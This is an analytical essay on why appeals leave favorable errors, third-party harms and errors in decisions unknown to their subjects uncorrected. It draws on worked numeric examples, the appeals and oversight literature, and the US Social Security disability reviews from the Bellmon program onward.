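# Errors no one appeals: favorable mistakes, harm to third parties and people unaware of a decision

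## What has to happen before an appeal can correct an error

An appeal is a request, from someone entitled to make it, to review and change a decision. Courts have heard appeals for centuries. Welfare agencies, patent offices, exam boards and social media companies now hear them too. As computer systems have come to make or shape more decisions, lawmakers have relied on appeals to protect against the systems' mistakes. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to contest some decisions that machines make on their own. In 2019 the Australian government proposed "contestability" as one of eight ethical principles for artificial intelligence. A decision system is contestable if people can challenge its decisions effectively.

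An appeal can correct an error only if someone complains about it, and many errors leave no one with a complaint, or no one allowed to bring one. The *decision subject* is the person or organization a decision is about. An *adverse error* is a wrong decision that goes against its subject, such as refusing a valid claim. A *favorable error* is a wrong decision that benefits its subject, such as granting an invalid claim. A *third party* is someone affected by a decision that is not about them, such as the neighbor of a factory that should never have received its permit. An *unaware subject* does not know that anyone made a decision about them, or does not know that a system took part in it.

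Favorable errors, errors that harm third parties, and errors in decisions people don't know about lead to few appeals or none. The cost and difficulty of appealing explain little of this. Even if appeals were free and took one click, the man who received a pension by mistake would not file one.

### The chain from error to correction

Before an appeal can correct an error, the error must harm an identifiable person. That person must then learn of the decision, disagree with it and file an appeal, and the reviewer must agree with them.

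Suppose a clerk at a disability agency swaps two spinal scans. A woman with a damaged spine now has a healthy scan in her file, and the agency refuses her claim. The error harms an identifiable person, who loses a monthly payment. The agency gives her what lawyers call *notice* by sending a letter about the refusal and her right to a review. She knows her back is damaged, so she disagrees and files for a review. The agency has to hear her because she has *standing*, the entitlement to challenge the decision. The reviewer opens the file, sees another patient's name on the scan and reverses the refusal.

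Her scan went into the file of a man with a healthy spine, and the agency granted his claim. He also gets a letter, so he knows about the decision. But the first condition for an appeal is missing because the error has not harmed him, and he would not meet the condition of disagreement either, because he doesn't want to change a decision that pays him. Taxpayers bear the loss, since the money comes from a public fund. If 4,000 such awards cost $10,000 each, the loss is $40 million, or 40 cents for each of 100 million taxpayers, none of whom knows about his award.

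When an error harms a third party, the appeal usually fails at a later step. The factory's neighbor is identifiable, and she may be furious. But the agency sent its letter to the factory, so she may hear of the permit only when the chimney starts to smoke, and may then find that she has no standing. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021), which draws lessons for appeals against algorithms from Australian administrative law, describes the usual requirements. A person needs standing, for instance because the decision affected them, and a tribunal can review only what legislation allows it to. Such a test will admit some neighbors and exclude others. The permit is also a favorable error, so the factory, the only party certain to have standing, has no reason to appeal.

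People cannot appeal a decision they don't know about. A job applicant whose application a program discarded, and who then hears nothing, has been harmed and would probably disagree with the decision if anyone told her. Less obviously, people may know the outcome but not how the institution reached it. A man who learns that investigators have picked him for a check, but not that a risk score led to his selection, can complain about the investigators but will not ask anyone to look at the score. Laws on notice vary widely in how much they require institutions to reveal about a decision and how it was reached. Even good practice tends to focus on notice of refusals. In the Australian system, according to Lyons and colleagues, officials should warn a person in advance when a decision is *likely to be adverse*.

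An appeal may still fail to correct the error, even for the woman with the swapped scan, because the reviewer may make a mistake or lack the power to put things right. In Australia, a review on the merits can replace the original decision with a new one. A court conducting judicial review can consider only whether the process was lawful, and if it was not, the court sends the matter back to the original decision maker.

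### A worked example

Suppose a benefits agency's system refuses 60,000 claims in a year and grants 40,000, and 10% of each are wrong. That makes 6,000 adverse errors and 4,000 favorable ones. Of the 6,000 people wrongly refused, 80% (4,800) know of the refusal. Half of those (2,400) disagree and appeal, and the reviewer agrees with 75% of them, which corrects 1,800 errors. The other 8,200 errors remain, including all 4,000 wrong grants.

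The calculation is a single product:

corrected errors = R × e × k × a × s

Here R is the number of refusals, e the share of refusals that are wrong, k the share of wrongly refused people who know, a the share of those who appeal, and s the share of appeals that succeed. With the numbers above, the product is 60,000 × 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.75 = 1,800 reversals. It does not include the number of grants or the share of grants that are wrong. If every wrongly refused person knew, appealed and won, k, a and s would all equal 1, and the agency would correct all 6,000 adverse errors but none of the 4,000 favorable ones. If the agency stopped telling people about refusals, k and the number of reversals would fall to 0, and all 10,000 errors would remain. A year without reversals could therefore mean either that the agency made no errors or that it told no one about its refusals.

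Suppose that a few years later the agency receives more invalid claims and its system misses many of them. It still refuses 60,000 and grants 40,000, but 5% of the refusals and 30% of the grants are now wrong.

| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals (of 60,000) | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Wrong grants (of 40,000) | 4,000 | 12,000 |
| All errors | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Wrongly refused people who know | 4,800 | 2,400 |
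| Appeals | 2,400 | 1,200 |
| Reversals | 1,800 | 900 |
| Reversal rate | 75% | 75% |
| Errors left after appeals | 8,200 | 14,100 |

Total errors have risen by half, while appeals and reversals have both fallen by half. The *reversal rate*, the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer overturns, has not changed. A manager who watched only the appeals would conclude that the system had improved, which is true of refusals but not of errors overall.

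A wrong refusal can leave someone without a home, while a wrong grant costs the fund some money, so many people would accept several wrong grants to avoid one wrong refusal. After appeals, the first system leaves 4,200 wrong refusals and 4,000 wrong grants, and the second leaves 2,100 and 12,000. Anyone who thinks a wrong refusal is more than about 3.8 times as bad as a wrong grant (8,000 ÷ 2,100) should prefer the second system. The second system is therefore not necessarily worse, but the appeals record cannot settle the question, because the 12,000 wrong grants do not appear in it.

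So far, the example has assumed that only wrongly refused people appeal. In practice, people who were correctly refused also appeal, and reviewers sometimes believe them. Suppose one in ten of the 54,000 people the first system rightly refused appeals, and the reviewer mistakenly sides with one in ten of those. That creates 540 new favorable errors. The agency now reports 2,340 reversals instead of 1,800, but the net number of errors removed falls to 1,260. If the reviewer sided with a third of the undeserving appellants, the new errors would exactly cancel the corrections, and the agency would report 3,600 reversals with no net reduction in errors. No later appeal would undo a mistaken reversal, because the only person who could bring one has just won. An agency that learns mainly from reversals may also become more inclined to grant, as the law professor Jonathan Masur argued about American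 patents.

### Why institutions rely on complaints anyway

Many institutions leave the detection of errors to the people they turn down, even though this misses many errors. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gave the best theoretical reason for doing so in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995). In his model, a person who has lost a case often knows better than the institution whether the decision was mistaken. If reviewers overturn mistaken decisions more often than correct ones, an appeal is worth more to people whose cases were wrongly decided, so they are more likely to appeal. The institution can then spend its effort on cases with a high share of errors, without having to work out for itself where the errors are.

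The benefits agency example shows how strongly appeals direct reviewers to files with errors. In the simple version, reviewers open 2,400 appealed files, all of which contain an error, and correct 1,800. If they had opened 2,400 files at random from the year's 100,000 decisions, about 240 would have contained an error.

But Shavell's argument depends on there being a losing party. An ordinary lawsuit always has one. A judgment that wrongly favors the plaintiff wrongly burdens the defendant, who knows the facts and wants it reversed, so there is someone to report errors in either direction. A benefit claim is between an applicant and an official, and when the official wrongly approves it, the loser in Shavell's sense is a fund rather than a person who knows the facts and wants the decision reversed.

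The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described the same trade-off in 1984, writing about how the US Congress supervises federal agencies. In what they called "police patrol" oversight, Congress itself examines a sample of an agency's activities for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, complain and seek a remedy, and it steps in when someone complains. Critics had accused Congress of neglecting oversight because it ran so few patrols. McCubbins and Schwartz answered that legislators sensibly prefer alarms, which take less of their time, catch violations a patrol would miss and earn them credit with the people they help. They also granted that alarms tend to serve individuals and interest groups more than the public at large. This limitation is relevant to favorable errors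 because the public at large bears the loss from them.

An appeal starts only when someone complains. In *sample review*, the institution checks decisions that it selects itself, at random or by a rule, whether or not anyone complained. Among 2,400 files drawn at random, the agency's reviewers would find about 240 errors in the first system and 360 in the second, and 288 of those 360 would be wrong grants. The reviewers would correct far fewer cases than the appeals process does, but they would know within a year that the system had got worse.

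### What the injured person does not know

In Shavell's account, the losing party knows that they lost. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980–81) starts earlier, with injuries that the injured person has not noticed, and describes three steps. In *naming*, a person comes to see an experience as an injury. In *blaming*, they hold somebody responsible for it, which turns the injury into a grievance. In *claiming*, they ask whoever they hold responsible for a remedy. A dispute exists only once that request is refused. The article's example of the start of this process is people living downwind of a nuclear test site. Some have cancer because of the exposure, some of those do not know that they are ill, and some who do know have never connected the illness with the tests.

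Felstiner and colleagues held that each of these stages is unstable and incomplete, and that most cases are lost early, well before they reach the lawyers and courts that scholars tend to study. Naming requires the first two links of the five-link chain, harm and knowledge, and people unaware of a decision drop out at this stage. The job applicant whose application a program discarded was injured, but she may attribute the rejection to a crowded field or bad luck. The man with the hidden risk score goes wrong at the blaming stage, because he blames the investigators. The framework also fits third parties, but it has little to offer on favorable errors because it starts from an injury, and the man with the swapped scan has none.

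### Mashaw and the management side

The case for reviewing decisions that nobody has complained about came out of welfare administration. In 1973 the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, adopted a recommendation on benefit programs such as veterans' benefits, Social Security and Medicare, based on a report by Jerry Mashaw, then a law professor at the University of Virginia. The recommendation, *Quality Assurance Systems in the Adjudication of Claims of Entitlement to Benefits*, called for what it termed positive caseload management, in which agencies develop ways to measure the accuracy, timeliness and fairness of their decisions, apply them continuously, and use the results to find out what needs fixing. It asked agencies to begin building statistical systems for this immediately.

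The stated concern was about errors against claimants, many of whom lacked the means to prepare a good claim or to pursue a hearing after a refusal. The remedy also covered errors in claimants' favor, because Mashaw's supporting report, which ACUS (1973) printed under the same title, included allowances as well as disallowances among the adjudications to assess. An agency that measures the accuracy of all its decisions will come across wrong grants even if it isn't looking for them.

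Mashaw called the idea the "management side of due process", which was also the title of his 1974 article in the *Cornell Law Review*. *Due process* is the American constitutional guarantee of fair procedure before the government takes something from a person. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court had held that welfare recipients were entitled to a hearing before an agency cut off their benefits. According to a short 2025 account on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors, Mashaw replied that fair hearings would not be enough to make decisions accurate, so agencies also needed a quality assurance system.

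The constitutional test for adequate procedure is mainly concerned with errors against the individual. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh the individual's interest, the government's interest and the risk of an "erroneous deprivation". A grant deprives nobody, so favorable errors count only indirectly, as a cost to the government of offering more procedure. This is defensible, because constitutional rights protect people against the state, and someone receiving a benefit needs no such protection. But a court that finds an agency's procedures adequate has therefore said little about whether the agency's grants are correct.

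Nearly fifty years after Mashaw's report, *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021), a draft report for the same body, quoted his description of appeals as "mysteriously selective" and summarized what researchers had since learned about the selection. People appeal cases they expect to win. Circumstances unrelated to the quality of a decision also matter. For example, detention affects whether an immigrant appeals a deportation order, however flawed the order is. Parties also often have "asymmetric appeal rights", where only people denied a benefit can appeal, so grants are rarely reviewed. One study the report cites found errors about as common in cases nobody appealed as in all cases together, and sample reviews of benefit awards do find wrong ones.

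They also doubted that appeals teach an agency much even about adverse errors, and they concluded that an agency should not rely only on the parties an error hurts to get it corrected. By the early 2000s the Social Security Administration had noticed that its reviewers' reasons for sending cases back to judges hardly changed from year to year, and that the judges whose cases came back went on deciding much as before.

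Appeals can still reveal some favorable errors by accident. In the story of the swapped scans, the reviewer who finds another patient's scan in the woman's file may ask where hers went, and so discover the man's award. Ho and colleagues suggest that agencies can do something similar at scale by looking for the judges, issues and types of case that generate unusual numbers of appeals, then examining the causes. This works where one fault produces errors in both directions, but a fault that produces only wrong grants, such as a form with no question about savings, generates no appeals to analyze.

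### Contesting algorithms

Most recent writing on how people might challenge algorithms starts with someone unhappy about a decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) call a decision contestable if its subject receives information that would support a demand to undo it, and they treat contestability as relevant when an individual "receives an unfavorable decision". The subject has to detect the error, and the relationship is adversarial because the institution may prefer that the subject not find it. Huang and Grote propose a "triggering standard", which requires evidence of a serious possibility of error. That is enough to start a review, whereas a stricter standard would require enough evidence to overturn the decision.

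Huang and Grote mainly ask whether counterfactual explanations can supply that evidence. These explanations state what would have changed the result, such as "you would have received the loan if your income were $5,000 higher". An applicant who learns that she would have got an interview if she had been white has strong grounds for a complaint. For errors in the data or the computation, Huang and Grote think such explanations are an inefficient tool. Nobody sends them to the people a system has wrongly favored, and it is hard to see how those people would use them. "You would have been refused if your file had contained your own scan" is true of the man in the example, but reporting it would be against his interest.

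Huang and Grote deliberately narrowed the concept of contestability. They separate it from *justification*, the question of whether an institution should be using a model at all. To justify a model's use, the developers and the institution must show that it is reliable over its whole record. In their scheme, favorable errors fall under justification. This clean division helps in deciding who owes what information to whom. But it also means that an institution could offer excellent contestability in their sense while a third of its grants were wrong, if nobody checked the justification.

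Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, in areas from hiring and credit to criminal justice, and asked what distinguished the successful challenges. Each case had to involve an adverse decision affecting identified people or groups who had tried to contest it through a formal channel. Among the cases that had ended, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they obtained evidence about the system and in 1 of the 11 where they obtained none. Stewart warns that selection probably explains much of the gap, and he coded all the cases himself.

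The missing cases matter more here than the success rates. Stewart sorts failed challenges into five types: the person does not know why the decision went against them; they have an explanation but no evidence to test it with; they have evidence but nowhere to take it; the forum has no clear standards; or they win and nothing changes. In all five, the person already knows that there was a decision. Lack of any explanation was the main obstacle in only about 7% of the cases, which Stewart notes may be because such people seldom get as far as litigation. People who never learn of the decision face an earlier obstacle, and a collection of lawsuits will include them only when somebody else has found them.

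Organizations outside the universities see contestability in much the same way. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) analyzed 65 submissions to the Australian government's consultation on its ethics principles, from companies, universities, public bodies and individuals. Submitters disagreed about what contestability is but agreed that it exists to protect individuals. The government's discussion paper had described the corresponding practical tool as an avenue of appeal for when an algorithm "negatively affects a member of the public".

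In 2019, the legal scholar Marco Almada, writing about the GDPR, argued for "contestability by design", under which developers build the means of challenge into a system from the start instead of leaving them to an appeals office afterward. Lyons and colleagues quote his minimum requirement that the system should let "users and third parties" effectively seek human intervention in a decision. He also wanted a representative sample of stakeholders to take part in the design, so that they could spot risks before the system made any decisions. This would help the factory's neighbor find the decision and give her somewhere to take her objection. It would do less about the man with the swapped scan, because letting third parties object helps when a particular third party has a reason to do so, and a taxpayer who is 40 cents poorer has no such reason.

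### When a favorable error has an opponent

Some favorable errors harm an identifiable party, and where the law recognizes that party, people appeal them. For example, the federal Railroad Retirement Board decides unemployment insurance claims by American railroad workers. The U.S. Code's *Claims for benefits* section for this program gives a hearing to a worker whose claim the Board refuses. It also lets the worker's "base-year employer", the railroad whose wages count toward the entitlement, appeal a granted claim on the ground that the grant was a mistake.

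The railroad meets every condition for an appeal. The harm to it is specific, because its contributions to the scheme depend partly on the benefits its own workers draw. It learns of the decision because the statute makes the employer a "properly interested party", and the Board has to notify such parties of their right to take part and send them its final decision within fifteen days. The railroad has standing before the Board and can go on to a federal court of appeals. The worker keeps receiving the money until the Board rules. If the railroad wins, the Board has to recover what it paid, if feasible by withholding part of later benefits. The same section applies when the Board has treated a company as a railroad employer and the company denies being one. The Board pays the worker and must look into the company's objection.

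Suppose the worked example included such an opponent, with an employer opposing every wrong grant, and that employers knew of decisions, appealed and won at the same rates as refused claimants. They would get 1,200 of the 4,000 wrong grants reversed in the first system and 3,600 of the 12,000 in the second. Total reversals would then be 3,000 in the first system and 4,500 in the second, rising by half as errors rose by half. The manager who watched only the appeals would be able to see that errors were increasing.

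The railroad has the same reason to attack a valid award as an invalid one. When the reviewer wrongly agrees with it, the result is a new error against a worker without a job, though that worker at least has standing to take the matter further. The railroad will also ignore mistaken awards too small to be worth contesting. Still, it reads each award critically because it may have to pay for it. Nobody has that reason to check a Social Security disability award, because the money comes from a common fund and no employer's bill goes up when a single claim is granted.

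## Disability and unemployment benefits: awards that no claimant appeals

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) runs two disability programs. Disability Insurance pays people who have worked and contributed long enough, and Supplemental Security Income (SSI) pays people in need, whatever their work record. To qualify for either, a person must have a physical or mental condition that is expected to last at least a year or end in death, and it must keep them from doing their old job or any other substantial work that exists in the national economy. Deciding whether someone with a bad back could do another job often takes judgment.

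A claim can pass through four levels before it reaches a court:

| Level | Who decides | Who can take the case further |
|---|---|---|
| First decision | A state agency (an examiner and a physician, working from records) | A refused claimant, within 60 days |
| Reconsideration | A different team at the same agency | A refused claimant, within 60 days |
| Hearing | An administrative law judge, employed by SSA, who meets the claimant | A refused claimant, within 60 days |
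| Appeals Council | SSA's final reviewing body | A refused claimant, in federal court |

A claimant who wins has little reason to appeal, and no one represents the Social Security Administration (SSA) at the hearing to object to an award. *Social Security's Bellmon Reviews* (1989), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, includes comments on this from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which SSA was then part of. HHS said that other agencies send a representative to the hearing who can appeal an award that looks wrong, whereas SSA's Appeals Council has to devise its own way of finding such awards. The council can review a judge's decision without a request ("on its own motion") within 60 days. Until the mid-1970s it reviewed every decision, but it stopped when the new Supplemental Security Income (SSI) program increased the caseload.

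### The Bellmon review

In 1980 Congress passed an amendment by Senator Henry Bellmon that required SSA to resume reviewing judges' decisions on its own motion. Judges' annual dispositions had grown from about 34,000 in 1970 to 172,000 in 1980, and the share of cases in which they awarded benefits had risen from 42% to 58%. Bellmon wanted more assurance that judges were not granting large numbers of awards inappropriately.

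The Social Security Administration acknowledged in *The Bellmon Report* (1982) that the judges may not have changed how they decided claims. State agencies had become much stricter, approving about a third of the claims they reconsidered in 1975 but only 15% in 1980. Stronger claims were therefore probably reaching the judges, who would have awarded a larger share of them even if they had gone on deciding as before. The rising share of awards could mean that judges were too generous or that the states were too harsh.

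SSA drew a sample of 3,600 decisions that judges had made between September 1980 and January 1981, about two-thirds of them awards. Two other groups then decided the cases again. The Office of Assessment, an internal quality unit, applied the detailed instructions that state agencies follow, and the Appeals Council applied the judges' own standards. Staff sealed each judge's decision in an envelope so that neither group knew the outcome. Neither group met the claimants, and the new decisions did not affect anyone's benefits.

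The judges had awarded 64% of the cases. The Council would have awarded 48%, and the Office of Assessment 13%.

The Council refused 37% of the judges' awards and granted 21% of the claims they had refused. In 3,600 typical decisions, about 2,300 would be awards and 1,300 refusals, so the Council would have refused about 850 of the awards and granted about 270 of the refused claims. These are estimates for the whole sample, because the Council was short of staff and re-decided only 2,183 cases, which SSA's statisticians then weighted. If the Council had simply been stricter than the judges, it would have reached about the same number of awards by refusing a quarter of theirs and agreeing with all their refusals. The 270 refused claimants could have asked the Council for a review, but nobody outside the agency would have asked for a review of the 850 awards.

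### Why disagreement is not proof of error

SSA treated the Council's decisions as the correct ones because the Council has the last word within the agency. That gives it authority, but it doesn't make it accurate. Using the state agencies' standards instead gives very different counts:

| Reviewer | Awards the reviewer would have refused (of 2,300) | Refusals the reviewer would have awarded (of 1,300) |
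|---|---|---|
| Appeals Council, using the judges' standards | 850 | 270 |
| Office of Assessment, using the states' standards | 1,890 | 50 |

By the Council's decisions, judges made about three favorable errors for every adverse one. By the Office of Assessment's, they made well over thirty.

Part of the gap arose because judges and state examiners applied different rules. In 28% of the cases, judges awarded benefits because the person could not manage even sedentary work, suffered severe pain, or had a mental disorder on top of a physical one. State examiners never used the first two as separate grounds and rarely used the third. Judges also gave considerable weight to the opinion of the claimant's own doctor, whereas state agencies relied on physicians they employed. The same award could therefore be right under one set of rules and wrong under the other. SSA responded by imposing a single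 set of standards on everyone, based on the stricter ones the states used.

For 1,000 of the cases, SSA also removed the claimant's testimony and any remarks about their appearance from the hearing transcript, then gave the files to 48 other judges. The award rate fell from 63% to 46%, close to the Council's 48%. The original judges may have seen evidence of disability that a file can't convey, or they may have felt sorry for the claimant. The 48 judges also knew that their decisions would affect nobody, which may have changed how they decided.

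New evidence explains another part. When SSA also removed everything claimants had added to the file since the state's last refusal, judges awarded benefits in only 31% of cases. A state refusal could thus be right when the state made it and wrong by the time of the hearing. Still, the judges would have approved that 31% on the same papers the states had used to refuse everyone in the sample.

Many cases are close enough that two careful people may decide them differently. Even when the Council and the judge both favored an award, they often disagreed about why. Of the claims that judges approved because the condition met the criteria in SSA's official list of disabling impairments, the Council approved only 41% on that basis.

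The agency also sorted judges into three groups by how often they awarded benefits. The Council agreed with 70% of the awards made by the least generous judges, 68% of those made by the middle group and 52% of those made by the most generous. SSA concluded that it should watch the most generous judges. But the Council would also have granted 24% of the claims that the least generous judges refused, compared with 17% of those that the most generous judges refused. Out of 100 decisions by the least generous judges, the Council would therefore have changed about 15 awards and 12 refusals.

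### Reviewing only the generous judges

In October 1981 the Social Security Administration began reviewing awards by the judges and hearing offices with the highest award rates. It did not review refusals because the Appeals Council would still see those that claimants appealed.

The judges' professional association sued, arguing that the program interfered with the independence that the Administrative Procedure Act gives them. The fullest account is by the federal judge who heard the case, Joyce Hens Green (1984), in *Ass'n of Administrative Law Judges v. Heckler*. SSA had put 106 judges, about 13% of the total, under review because of their high award rates, and at first planned to check every award they made. An internal working group had recommended in August 1980 that the agency review at least some refusals, to avoid biasing decisions, and the agency's lawyers later gave similar advice.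 Louis Hays, the official in charge, decided to start with awards alone, partly because claimants already brought many refusals to the Council, the Council seldom found grounds to take them up, and he had limited resources. The association presented evidence of significant problems among the refusals that nobody had appealed.

In September 1982 Hays told the judges that if a judge's performance did not improve after further review, he would consider "other steps". The judges understood this as a threat of dismissal, although he denied that it was one. One judge testified that he had begun to practice "defensive adjudication". Hays's performance plan mentioned reducing award rates, though he said this was only an expected effect of better decisions.

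The program changed during the dispute. SSA switched from choosing judges by their award rates to choosing them by how often the Council had found fault with their awards (in April 1982 according to Green, in December according to HHS). In mid-1983 it added some unappealed refusals by judges whose other refusals the Council often took up. In June 1984 it replaced selection by judge with national random samples of awards and of unappealed refusals.

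Green ruled that September. She found that the agency's focus on award rates had created an "untenable atmosphere of tension and unfairness" that violated the spirit of the Act, though not any specific provision. She found no evidence that any judge had consciously given in to the pressure, but thought it might have affected the outcome of some close cases. Since the agency had already changed course, she ordered nothing and entered judgment for the government. She thought a fairer way to check accuracy was to select cases at random from both awards and refusals.

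A review program may have a larger effect on the cases it never examines than on those it does. Judges' award rate fell from 61.8% in 1981 to 54.5% in 1983, then returned to 61.5% by 1986. GAO declined to say whether the reviews caused the drop, because the law and the economy had also changed. If the reviews caused all of it, judges refused about 14,000 more people in 1983 than they otherwise would have. The figures do not show how many of those people were disabled.

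### What happened to the awards that random review overturned

By fiscal 1985, SSA was choosing the awards it reviewed at random from certain Disability Insurance cases. GAO followed the 5,860 awards reviewed that year. The Appeals Council let 91% stand, reversed 231 and sent 298 back to judges for a new decision.

The Council was therefore objecting to 9% of awards, whereas in the blind review it had disagreed with 37%. This does not necessarily mean it had changed its mind about how generous judges were, because the two reviews used different standards. In the blind review it decided each case from scratch. In the live program it could act only if the judge had abused their discretion, made an error of law or lacked substantial evidence, or if the case raised a broad policy question. A debatable award therefore stood if a reasonable judge could have made it.

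A claimant whose award is overturned has a strong reason to appeal. Of the 231 people whose awards the Council reversed, 136 went to court. The courts upheld the Council in 12 of those cases, reversed it in 59 and sent 64 back, with one still pending. By January 1989, 434 of the 529 claimants whose awards the Council had reversed or sent back had received benefits. The program kept 92 people off the rolls, 1.6% of the sample. GAO recorded that 66 of those 92 had given up, so for most of them no court or later hearing had confirmed that they were ineligible. Some may have known that their claims were weak, and others may have run out of money or energy.

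HHS objected to counting the later awards against the Council. Many claimants had brought new evidence or become sicker, so the Council could have been right to reverse the earlier awards. The objection is fair, and it also applies when a judge awards benefits that a state agency refused, because the judge may have a different file or the claimant may be sicker.

GAO estimated that the year's reviews cost SSA about $2.4 million and saved $6.2 million in benefits. But all 5,860 claimants had to wait, usually for about a month, so roughly 64 people waited for each one kept off the rolls. Most of those with lawyers on contingency paid about $120 more in fees, because the lawyers took a share of back payments. In 1988 Congress eased the wait by providing interim benefits when the Council took more than 110 days. The agency also wasted much of the value of its random sample because it became wary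 of using the results after the lawsuit. By the time of GAO's study, nobody was summarizing them.

In 1998 SSA changed its regulations in response to the lawsuit. Under the new rules, it may select judges' decisions for review before payment at random or by features of the case, but not by who made the decision or in which office.

### Checking half of all state awards before payment

State agencies make most awards, and Congress requires a much larger check of these. The Social Security Administration (SSA) must now review at least half of the states' disability awards to adults before paying them. The *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations* contains the figures for fiscal 2024 ("pre-effectuation" means before payment begins).

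That year SSA reviewed 358,000 decisions, nearly all of them new awards. It returned about 14,700 to the states for correction, and the states changed about 5,700 of those to refusals. SSA expected about 3,200 of the refusals to stand after all appeals, and the other 2,500 or so people, more than four in ten, to get their benefits eventually. It estimated the lifetime savings at $919 million, including $293 million in Medicare costs, and the cost of the reviews and resulting appeals at $74 million. That is about $12 saved for each dollar spent, and about $290,000 saved for each refusal that lasts.

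When SSA introduced these reviews in 1980, it reversed awards before anyone had told the claimants about them. The claimant would get an ordinary refusal letter and could appeal the refusal, but might never learn that the state had first approved the claim.

SSA reversed about 1.6% of the awards it reviewed, but this is not the error rate among all state awards because SSA reviewed some types of award more often than others. Reviewers covered 71% of first-level awards to people who qualified under both disability programs and 43% of those to people who qualified only for Disability Insurance. The figure also depends on the reviewers being right.

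### How SSA samples refusals

SSA must check half of awards, but no similar rule covers refusals. The statute applies to new awards and to decisions to keep paying someone already on the rolls. The check can therefore correct only errors in claimants' favor, while appeals correct errors against them. The two might balance if nearly everyone who was wrongly refused appealed, but Mashaw proposed quality assurance because he doubted this.

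The agency also samples refusals, but on a much smaller scale and usually without changing the outcome. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Review of Administrative Law Judges' Decisions* (2012) reports that a separate quality office reviewed 1,022 awards and 1,022 refusals that judges had issued in 2009 and 2010. Reviewers disagreed with 14% of the awards and 10% of the refusals.

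For this review the office had chosen only awards in which it had previously checked the state's original refusal, so the 14% does not describe awards in general. The choice also shows that SSA was sampling state refusals too. The office dropped the restriction in fiscal 2011, and in partial results that September it disagreed with 5% of 193 awards and 2% of 219 refusals.

These reviews took place after the decisions had become final, so SSA ordinarily left both kinds of error uncorrected and used the findings for training. A disabled person who reviewers thought had been wrongly refused would usually have received no money because of the review. The Appeals Council separately reviewed some judges' decisions before payment and could change the outcome. In fiscal 2011 it reviewed 3,692 cases this way, all of them awards. The agency said it would add refusals the following year.

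A state examiner with a borderline claim therefore knows that an award has an even chance of being reviewed within weeks, and that a refusal probably won't be reviewed unless the claimant asks. The judges complained of similar pressure in the 1980s. It is hard to say how much this pressure affects state examiners, since a refusal overturned on appeal can also embarrass them.

### Unemployment insurance

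Unemployment insurance has two protections against wrong awards that disability insurance lacks. The first is that employers can contest awards, as they can in the railroad workers' program. But while an employer knows whether a worker quit or was laid off, it has little way of knowing whether he is still looking for work two months later, which also affects his eligibility.

Through its Benefit Accuracy Measurement program, the US Labor Department has states take random samples of both paid and denied unemployment claims. Investigators re-examine each claim and determine what the decision should have been, which gives separate error rates for payments and denials.

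In the early 1980s, SSA ran an experiment in which an agency employee represented it at some hearings where the claimant had a lawyer. This representative gathered evidence, could recommend an award, and could refer an award to the Appeals Council if they thought the judge was wrong. The judges' association called the representatives prosecutors. Green found no evidence that they had interfered with any judge's independence, but she advised the agency to reconsider having the representatives and the judges ultimately answer to the same official.

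### Does the greater harm of a wrong refusal justify one-sided correction?

If a wrong refusal does far more harm than a wrong award, an appeals system that corrects only wrong refusals may be biased in the right direction. American criminal law has a similar, deliberate bias. Prosecutors can't appeal an acquittal, and most people accept that some guilty defendants will go free as a result. A wrong award also usually helps someone with a real illness who falls somewhat short of the legal definition. Ho and colleagues write that wrong refusals injure people who are often vulnerable and that wrong awards drain public money and weaken confidence in the program, but they don't say how to weigh these harms against each other.

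One reply is that knowing how bad each kind of error is doesn't tell you how many there are. If a wrong refusal is ten times as bad as a wrong award, the wrong refusals in the Bellmon review did more harm in total by the Council's decisions (270 × 10 against 850), but the wrong awards did more by the Office of Assessment's decisions (1,890 against 50 × 10). As in the worked example, which kind of error did more harm depends on how many of each there were, and appeals don't provide those counts.

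A second reply is that an agency can favor claimants openly, by telling its examiners to approve close cases, and everyone can then read the rule and argue about it. But a bias that results from who appeals can grow without anyone choosing it, as the record of American patents suggests.

A rough calculation shows what unequal harms imply for the review of state awards. Let a wrong award count as 1 unit of harm, worth the $290,000 it costs the government on average, and let a wrong refusal count as *w* units. Each reversal that was right removes 1 unit, and each one that was wrong adds *w*. If a share *q* of the 3,200 lasting reversals are mistakes, and the $74 million cost equals about 260 wrong awards, then

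net benefit = 3,200 × (1 − q) − 3,200 × q × w − 260

The 2,500 people who get their benefits only after an appeal also suffer while they wait for money they need. If each delay is a tenth as bad as a wrong refusal, the delays subtract another 250 × w. The table gives the share of lasting reversals that could be mistaken before the program did more harm than good.

| How bad a wrong refusal is, compared with a wrong award | Break-even share of mistakes, ignoring delay | Break-even share, counting delay |
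|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 46% | 42% |
| 4 times as bad | 18% | 12% |
| 10 times as bad | 8% | 1% |

Nobody has measured *q*. Someone who thinks a wrong refusal is four times as bad can support the reviews unless more than about one in eight of the lasting reversals is a mistake. Someone who thinks it is ten times as bad should probably oppose them, because the delays alone would offset most of the benefit. The courts' treatment of the Council's reversals in 1985 gives some reason for concern, although that was a different kind of review and those cases had already reached a judge. The calculation may also understate the benefit of the reviews, since some of the 2,500 will win because they have since become sicker, and the prospect of review may make state examiners more careful.

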